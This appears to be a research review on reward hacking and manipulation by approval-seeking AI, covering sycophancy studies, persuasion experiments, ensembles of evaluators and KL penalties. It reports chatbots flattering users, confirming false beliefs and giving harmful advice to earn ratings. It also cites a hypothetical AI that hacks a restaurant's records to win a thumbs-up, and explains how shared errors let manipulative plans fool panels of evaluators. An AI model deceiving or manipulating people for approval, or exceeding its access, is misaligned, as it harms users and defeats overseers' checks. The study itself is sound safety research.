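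OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable user data. Those data couldn't have resolved the testers' concern, since they included the same kind of rating that the update had partly trained on. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

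The episode shows that a flattering model can pass a large company's checks. It is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

Meta ran an experiment that isolates the effect of user approval much better. Users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained an approval model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

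| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The approval model did its job well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts, and real users did give more hearts to the versions trained on it. The helpfulness score fell anyway, because hearts and helpfulness are different things. (The score comes from another reward model, trained on expert comparisons, so it is an estimate.)

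The new replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. They were also more likely to end the conversation, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" several times in a row. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Much of this is too trivial to call manipulation, but the experiment followed the whole process from a learned model of approval to the reactions of real users, and the chatbot won more approval while apparently becoming less useful.

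Flattery can do more harm when somebody asks for advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the protagonist was wrong, then read an AI reply that either took the protagonist's side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to affirm users about as often as commercial models do or to affirm them less.

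People who got the flattering replies were more convinced that they, or the protagonist, had been in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale for the written conflicts and one point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 10% respectively. Yet in both experiments they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

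A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that left people less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues didn't carry out that training, so their result shows the incentive but not what behaviour it would produce. They also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't check whether the participants went on to apologise.

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations may also differ in other ways, and nobody knows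 how the same users would have rated more careful replies.

The same paper reports a direct test of search against an approval model, with a less worrying result. The researchers had Claude draft 3,600 conversations designed to tempt a model into undermining the user's judgement, and kept the 360 that most often did so in a trial. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share that undermined the user. The search was mild, since the best of 32 is only about 2.5 nats from the base distribution. The test also counted a direct answer to a moral question as a failure, even when the user had asked for one, and many people would call that honest advice. Even so, this search should have selected more manipulative answers if they always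 outscored honest ones.

### Lastingly changing the rater

A person who enjoys a flattering reply may forget it by the evening. To show that a system has a lasting effect on people, researchers have to follow up with them later, and few have done so.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

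To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. For the smallest open model, with 8 billion parameters, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a far larger commercial model.

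The same selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points with the open models. By contrast, training those models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that about 30% of claims would be inaccurate if a model combined the features that made it most persuasive, compared with 16% on average.

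Replies persuaded people when they contained many factual claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. If this explanation is right, the search made replies less accurate by favouring those with many claims, and didn't need to select for falsehoods.

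The search was also very mild. Choosing the best of 12 replies shifts each reply's distribution at most about 1.6 nats from the base distribution, far less than the distances at which Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

A month after one of the experiments, the researchers contacted participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. This is good evidence that a few minutes of conversation can still affect opinions a month later. However, the reward model hadn't selected GPT-4o's replies in that experiment, so we don't know whether the extra persuasion from selection lasts as long. The reward model also predicted changes of opinion, not approval. Training on approval would favor changing people's opinions only if they then rated the system more highly.

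Not every lasting change of view is the result of manipulation. Someone who changes her view of a housing policy after reading accurate figures in a conversation has learned something. If the figures are false, she has been deceived, and she may not be able to tell the difference.

Evidence of deeper change comes mostly from individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, including conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected. Most expressed no regret. Among rated conversations, those with signs of a newly adopted false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average, as one would expect if people don't notice they have been misled. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements with bad results,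 which many of them had noticed. In some of these cases, users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it.

Other users seemed to depend on the chatbot for ordinary decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits. Such cases are rare. Even the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user had become dependent through using the chatbot or had come to it in the middle of a crisis. The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in who was using and rating them.

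None of this tests the incentive described earlier, in which a system accepts low ratings now in order to change a person so that they give higher ratings later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, which might have rewarded this strategy. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. They expect better training methods to change that, but no experiment has yet shown a system learning to change real people over time, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

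### Were the simulated users too easy to fool?

Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned the most extreme behaviour in these studies, and they were trained on feedback from language models playing users. A language model that predicts how a person would rate a reply is itself an approval model, so the chatbots may simply have learned to exploit its errors. If the simulated users reward encouragement to take drugs and real patients never would, the experiment shows modelling error and provides little evidence about how easily people can be manipulated.

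Williams and colleagues reply that real users can give misguided ratings because they want agreement, overlook delayed harm or can't see what the chatbot has done. Some may even want to train it to misbehave. Because 2% of users were enough, the simulation doesn't have to be realistic for most people.

This reply works better for some settings than for others. In the booking setting, even users who aren't gullible will be pleased to hear that the ticket is booked if they can't see that the tool has failed. They will give a low rating only if asked again after discovering the truth. In the therapy setting, whether the reply works depends on how many real people would reward encouragement to take drugs and whether the chatbot could recognise them. The thumbs-up data from Claude suggest that some users reward replies that confirm their false beliefs, but don't show how many would reward something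 that harmful. For the advice setting, the researchers call their own assumptions unrealistic, because the simulated users always have a good experience after doing the harmful thing.

The experiment with human evaluators avoids this problem, but the deception it produced was milder. A system usually has little information about individual paid raters, so it can learn tricks that work on the average rater but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. A chatbot that talks to a user, and perhaps remembers earlier conversations, has much more information about that person. Williams and colleagues therefore expect ordinary users to be easier to manipulate than paid raters. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a chatbot on real users in conversations as sensitive as these.

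### Did any of these systems search against a model of approval?

Another objection is that these systems learned from approval itself, while the argument about manipulative plans concerns a planner that searches against a learned model of approval. The first half of this objection is mostly wrong:

| Work | What scored the replies | How the search worked | Whose reactions the researchers measured |
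|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, questions | Reward models trained on human judgements | Reinforcement learning | Human evaluators |
| The same, programs | Two simple tests | Reinforcement learning | Human evaluators |
| Williams and colleagues | Language models playing users | Repeated training on their ratings | Simulated users |
| OpenAI | Several rewards, one based on user ratings | Reinforcement learning | ChatGPT users |
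| Han and colleagues | Models of hearts, helpfulness and safety | Repeated training on the best of 4 replies | Users of Meta's chatbot |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A model of changes in opinion | Best of 12 or 20 replies at each turn | Survey participants |

Most of these searches used a learned model of people's reactions. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned thumbs-up ratings into a reward, but some model presumably had to predict the ratings, because users hadn't seen the answers that training produced.

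The second half of the objection is correct, because none of these systems was an explicit planner. They found misleading replies by sampling, and in most cases training then made similar replies more likely. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this is weak evidence either way about whether the chatbot was aiming for a high rating.

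Planning would matter most in situations unlike those in training. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks into the restaurant's records and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that he has a table and gives a thumbs-up. A planner that understood restaurants and could predict the thumbs-up might choose this trick without having stumbled on it in training.

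Dragan argued in October 2024 that errors in reward models did little damage because systems couldn't yet pursue the resulting goals well in new situations, and that the serious risks would begin when they could. Models have become far more capable since then, but the experiments described here used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly in short conversations. None tested whether a system that can plan would work out a new way to mislead the people whose approval it was seeking.

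## Do ensembles of evaluators remove the errors?

A plan that exploits one approval model's mistake may get an ordinary score from another model. Developers can therefore train an ensemble of several models and search for plans that score well with all of them. This works against mistakes that only one member makes, but much less against errors that every member makes in the same direction, and manipulative plans are likely to cause these shared errors.

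### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for combining the members' scores. A developer can take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the mean when the members disagree. The penalty is a constant times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The table applies the three rules to four invented plans, with a constant of 0.5.

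| Plan | Evaluators' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good plan | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Unusual good plan | 2, 5, 6, 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Fools one evaluator | 3, 3, 3, 15 | 6.0 | 3 | −7.5 | 3 |
| Fools all four | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.4 | −10 |

All three rules pick the last plan if it is available. Without it, the mean picks the plan that fools one evaluator, and the other two rules pick the ordinary good plan, although the unusual one is slightly better.

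The rules need scores on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training on comparisons doesn't provide one, since it fixes only the differences between scores. If one member scored everything 10 points lower than the rest, the minimum would be that member's score. They therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

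### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters and five smaller reward models. The five started from the same pretrained network, used the same data, and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

Even this small difference helped. With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 answers, each of the three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model. The gain was about 75% when the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the labels. With those noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising disagreement did not.

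In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only after the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a constant of 0.01. A single reward model needed a constant of 0.2 to stop it, and that larger penalty made the final answers considerably worse. Most of the benefit came from the ensemble's first four members.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less encouraging conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining were each used to select the best of 16 answers, they selected different answers more than half the time.

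Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining than when they shared it. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the unoptimised system. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had chosen it, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining had chosen it.

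Some failures survived in every ensemble:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists.
- A summariser trained on human preferences wrote summaries twice as long and copied much more of the original text.
- A summariser trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

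The lists are the most interesting case because the raters showed no preference for them. Only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so the ensemble members had apparently extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can be confidently wrong together far from the training data.

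The labels probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Coste and colleagues reversed some of theirs at random, which doesn't teach a reward model to favour any particular feature. People's mistakes and tastes are more consistent, so every member of an ensemble can learn them.

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging, introduced as WARM in a 2024 paper, avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had tried it only on models with shared pretraining, which provide a less useful kind of diversity. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested WARM and Coste and colleagues' three rules in reinforcement learning. Their own method, which merges specialised parts of one model, generally kept the gold score higher, though its score also declined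 after a peak. They say that both ensembles and weight averaging can remain vulnerable when the models being combined share biases.

### How many independent evaluators is a panel worth?

Suppose that *J* evaluators have errors of equal variance σ², and that the average correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. The variance of their mean error combines *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², all divided by *J*²:

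variance of the mean error = σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)/*J*.

A panel of *N* evaluators with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/*N*. The correlated panel is therefore worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)

independent evaluators. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

| Evaluators | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
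|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.67 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of evaluators is worth more than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the answer chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%.

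Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

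Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison somewhat favours people, because their majority view also defined the right answer, and some items are ambiguous enough that a model may defensibly disagree with the majority. But the nine models were also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a test in which they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

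*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), an August preprint, applies the same formula to reward models under search. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. When the search chose the best of 32 answers, using all four reward models instead of one reduced the amount by which the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. This overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for answers written by one model, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for answers written by another. The quality gap between the chosen answer and the best one available shrank much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

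Those figures rely on a separate reward model as the standard of truth, so a second audit used school maths problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tried six methods of using five reward models, including the mean, the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the measured correlations. The mean selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems and the other five methods for between 7.5% and 10.8%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Using five reward models instead of one did improve the results, by about 3 percentage points on average. The system that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, which limited how well the audit could distinguish good methods from bad ones.

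### What search does to a panel

Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how far a panel can overrate the winner. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then for *K* candidates

average overstatement ≤ *b* + √(2*v* log *K*).

Here *b* is an error that the panel makes equally on every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The quantity *v* measures the spread of the mean error, and for normal errors it equals the variance calculated above.

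The proof starts from the fact that the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all *K* errors. It follows that, for any positive number *t*, the average largest error is at most (log *K*)/*t* + *tv*/2. Minimizing this expression over *t* gives the square root. The average loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this bound.

If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and *b* is zero, the limits are:

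| Candidates | One evaluator | Five, *r* = 0.5 | Unlimited, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Searching through more candidates can cancel the benefit of a larger panel. Five evaluators scoring 100,000 candidates have the same limit as one evaluator scoring 1,000.

The slow growth of the square root would be reassuring if the condition about tails held. Take the earlier toy case, in which one plan in 10,000 is manipulative, scores 8 and is worth −10. Suppose five evaluators make independent errors on ordinary plans but all overrate the manipulative ones by the same 18 points. Because this shared error is rare, it raises the measured correlation only to about 0.03, and the formula treats the panel as equivalent to 4.4 independent evaluators. But to cover an 18-point error this frequent, *v* must be at least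 17.6. The limit for 10,000 candidates is then 18, which allows the whole error. A correlation measured on ordinary plans therefore provides almost no information about this danger.

Averaging can even help a manipulative plan win. Suppose a search includes 10,000 ordinary plans and one manipulative plan that all five evaluators score at 5. With one evaluator, the highest-scoring ordinary plan gets about 5.4, and the manipulative plan wins only about 13% of the time. Averaging five evaluators shrinks the errors that lifted ordinary plans above 5, so the highest ordinary score falls to about 4.2 and the manipulative plan wins more than 97% of the time. The ensemble does choose better among ordinary plans, where the winner's true value rises from about 2.7 to 3.5.

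A search that learns from earlier scores weakens the guarantee further. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to such a search only if the errors still average zero and have the same light tails, given all the search's earlier results. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it increases the frequency of answers that the panel has overrated.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

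One might hope to detect shared errors by studying the scores closely enough. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Write each evaluator's score for a plan as the plan's true value plus that evaluator's error:

*s_j* = *v* + *e_j*.

(Here *v* is the plan's true value again, not the spread.) Now choose any amount *h* for each plan, add it to the true value and subtract it from every evaluator's error. The scores are unchanged:

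*s_j* = (*v* + *h*) + (*e_j* − *h*).

If five evaluators all give a plan 8, the plan may be worth 8, or it may be worth −10, with all five wrong by 18. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from them alone, including the amount of disagreement, can distinguish the two.

Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of two independent parts, one shared by all the evaluators and one specific to that evaluator. Averaging *J* evaluators leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *J*. Disagreement depends only on the individual part, so the mean can be fairly accurate when the evaluators often disagree and badly wrong when they agree closely. Any method that searches for attacks by finding plans on which evaluators disagree will miss the errors they share.

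Detecting an error shared by the whole panel requires outside information, such as a checked answer or a rating by someone who knows more. That information can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that if a single stronger evaluator's ratings are treated as the truth, its random mistakes look exactly like a shared error. The four reward models estimated to be equivalent to 1.5 independent ones may therefore have been somewhat more independent than they appeared.

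Two outside measures with unrelated mistakes would solve this problem, because only the panel's real shared error would appear in comparisons with both. In a simulation where the correct variance was 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two gave 0.62. Real measures with unrelated mistakes are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The guaranteed limit they calculated from 80 pairs of maths answers was no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

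### Would the members agree on a manipulative plan?

Members of an ensemble can differ in their modelling error, the gap between a member's score and the rating the person would give. But if they all predict the same person's ratings, they share the judgement error in those ratings, and none of the three rules can reduce that error.

Five estate agents who had studied the same client would all predict that he would love a freshly painted house with hidden damp. They would agree more closely as they got to know him better, so a penalty for disagreement among them would shrink as their predictions improved.

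Flattery provides the best evidence that real evaluators share an error of this sort. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that human raters systematically reward flattering or agreeable answers, and that a match with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model learns to reward agreement from biased labels, and how optimisation then increases agreement if agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

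Evaluators also share errors that people don't make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested language-model judges on pairs of answers, one more sycophantic than the other. The judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Four reward models trained on the same preference data were also skewed in some of the same ways.

However, the size of the error can vary a great deal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took maths questions that a reward model had judged correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Five reward models switched to the user's answer in 25%, 51%, 60%, 76% and 87% of cases. Suppose these rates applied to the same questions, and a panel of the five accepted the wrong answer only if every member did. If the members' errors were independent, the panel would fail about 5% of the time. If the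 most resistant member failed only where the others also failed, the panel would fail 25% of the time. Either rate is much lower than those of most members, though a strong search would concentrate on the cases where the whole panel still fails.

### Evaluators with different information

One possible remedy is to choose evaluators whose training data don't all lack the same information. If four were trained on the judgments of people who had only visited the houses, and a fifth on the judgments of people who had read surveyors' reports, the fifth should give a damp house a low score.

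One informed member can protect the client if the combining rule lets its score outweigh the majority's. Suppose the four give the damp house 9 and the fifth gives it 3, while all five give a sound house 7. The damp house wins under the mean rule, with a score of 7.8. It loses under the minimum rule, where it scores 3, and under the disagreement penalty from the first table, where it scores 4.9.

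Changing where the ratings come from may not be enough if the new raters can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators approved more of a language model's wrong answers after it was trained against either of two reward models built from different people's ratings. The researchers didn't test whether either reward model would have rejected the misleading arguments that the other rewarded.

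Some shared errors may also come from training that takes place before the ratings are used. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training. In one open model with 3 billion parameters, 81% of replies to open-ended questions validated the user after training on example answers, and 74% did so in the final version, after training on preferences. A reward model built on the same network wouldn't necessarily favor flattering replies, but if it did, replacing the raters wouldn't remove that error.

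*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examines a larger change, in which the reward depends on separate grades for the items in a written rubric, and people's preferences help determine how much each item counts. A bias that the rubric doesn't represent is harder to learn from the labels, and developers can require that a high grade for sycophancy never raises the reward, whatever the raters preferred. But the grader still has to recognise the sycophancy. If it gives the more flattering of two answers the lower sycophancy grade, even a large penalty can favour that answer.

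Evidence for the reply is strongest where one evaluator can check facts that the others can't, such as the answer to a maths problem or whether a program passes a full set of tests. For advice, politics and long plans, the reply rests mostly on argument. None of these experiments trained some members on ratings from better-informed people and then searched hard for plans that satisfied the whole panel. The fifth evaluator would mark down houses with ordinary damp, so such a search would instead favour houses with defects that surveyors also miss. The harm would depend on how common and serious those defects were.

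## Do penalties, pessimism and limited search keep the plan safe?

Adding evaluators does little about an error they all share. Developers can also restrain the search, so that a wrong score has less influence on what the system does. They can penalise the system for moving away from its base distribution, score each plan by a cautious estimate of its value, or pick at random among many good plans instead of taking the best one. Each method has a mathematical guarantee but gives up some of the improvement a stronger search might have found.

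### Staying close to the base distribution

With the usual KL penalty, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[*s*] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π[*s*] is the average score of the policy's answers and β again sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*s*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, an answer that scores three points more than another becomes e³, or about 20, times more probable relative to it. Halving β raises that factor to about 400. A rare answer can therefore become common if its score is high enough. In the toy case where one plan in 10,000 is manipulative and scores 8, a β of 1 raises the share of manipulative plans to about 10%, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 94%.

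Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the reward model, but the gold score showed no measurable improvement, so the gap between them grew. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

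### Why heavy tails defeat the penalty

If the base distribution's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay close to that distribution and still have a wildly inflated score, so a KL penalty doesn't rule this out. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds that score while staying within that divergence.

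To build one, pick a high threshold *t* and raise the probability of scoring above it to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. The average score then rises by at least about *c*, because each of the extra answers scores more than *t*. The KL divergence is roughly

(*c*/*t*) × log((*c*/*t*) / *P*₀(*t*)),

where *P*₀(*t*) is the base distribution's probability of scoring above *t*. As *t* grows, *c*/*t* shrinks. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for this, so the divergence falls towards zero.

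The table shows the construction with *c* = 10 for the earlier heavy-tailed example, in which the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it, before | After | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

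In the last row, the policy changes only one answer in 100,000. If errors are independent of true value, average quality is no better than at the start, although the average score has risen by 15 points. The theorem removes the guarantee of improvement, but it doesn't imply harm. Changing so few answers does little damage unless the new answers are disastrous.

Training may not find such policies either, since they are only one family among those with high scores. Kwa and colleagues also extend their reassuring result about independent, light-tailed errors to the penalty. With such errors, if true value has a light tail and no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the decline Gao's team measured came from errors that depend on an answer's quality.

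A KL penalty works well against gibberish. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable under the base policy that using it for 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The meaningless strings that Zhang's team later found scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, but if they were similarly improbable, using one for 1% of answers would add about as much divergence and raise the average by only about a quarter of a point. The penalty gives no such protection against fluent, flattering answers, because language models readily write that kind of text.

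Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games often limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But a cap misstates the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A share-trading program with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### A penalty that grows faster

KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of how much more probable each answer has become. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

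χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers *y* drawn from π, of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), minus 1.

An answer that has become a thousand times more probable contributes about 7 to the first average and 1,000 to the second. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show how this affects the best policy. If scores span a range *R*, a KL penalty lets an answer become up to about exp(*R*/β) times more probable, while their chi-squared penalty limits that factor to roughly 1 + *R*/β. With a range of 10 and a β of 1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

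The same value of β doesn't have the same effect in the two formulas, so a fair comparison sets each penalty to achieve the same improvement among honest plans. For the toy case, in which manipulative plans are worth −10, this gives:

| Average true value of the ordinary plans chosen | Manipulative share with KL | Overall true value with KL | Manipulative share with chi-squared | Overall true value with chi-squared |
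|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.46 | 0.05% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 10% | −0.09 | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 94% | −9.3 | 6% | 1.2 |

The chi-squared penalty is far safer here, although it still lets manipulative plans become hundreds of times more common in the last row.

Huang and colleagues build the penalty into a method that trains a policy directly on human comparisons. Under their assumptions, the policy falls short of any rival policy π* by at most a constant times √(*C*/*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons and *C* is the average of π*(*y*)/π₀(*y*) over the rival's answers. For a rival that always gives one answer, which the base distribution gives once in a thousand tries, *C* is 1,000. Matching that rival to a given accuracy takes a thousand times as many comparisons as matching the base distribution. The guarantee is strong for behaviour that the data cover well and weak for everything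 else. (The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.)

They compared their method with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is widely used and relies on a KL penalty. Both started from a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged how often the resulting summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
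| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did equally well with the usual settings in the first row. DPO collapsed when the penalty was weak, whereas the chi-squared method lost only a few points.

The theorem does not rule out manipulative plans, because it treats whatever produced the raters' choices as the true reward. It therefore limits only modelling error. If raters consistently prefer flattery and the comparisons cover flattery well, the theorem guarantees that the policy will do nearly as well by the raters' standard as the best flattering policy the guarantee covers.

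### Correlation with true value

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that refers to true value directly. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value for behaviour under the base policy. Measure the gain in average score, *G_s*, and the gain in average true value, *G_v*, in standard deviations of each under the base policy. Then

*G_v* ≥ (*G_s* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)) / *r*.

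If *r* is 0.9, a policy that gains one standard deviation of score at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must gain at least 0.63 standard deviations of true value. If the same gain in score takes a divergence above about 5.3, the formula no longer guarantees any gain in true value. Under the formula, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − *r*²), so a less trustworthy score requires a stronger penalty to keep the policy closer to the base. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this rule.

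Unlike the formula for panels of evaluators, this one requires only finite variances rather than light tails, and it covers errors that all evaluators share. In the toy case, *r* is about 0.7. A policy that always chose a manipulative plan would have a divergence of about 10,000, so it would never qualify for the guarantee.

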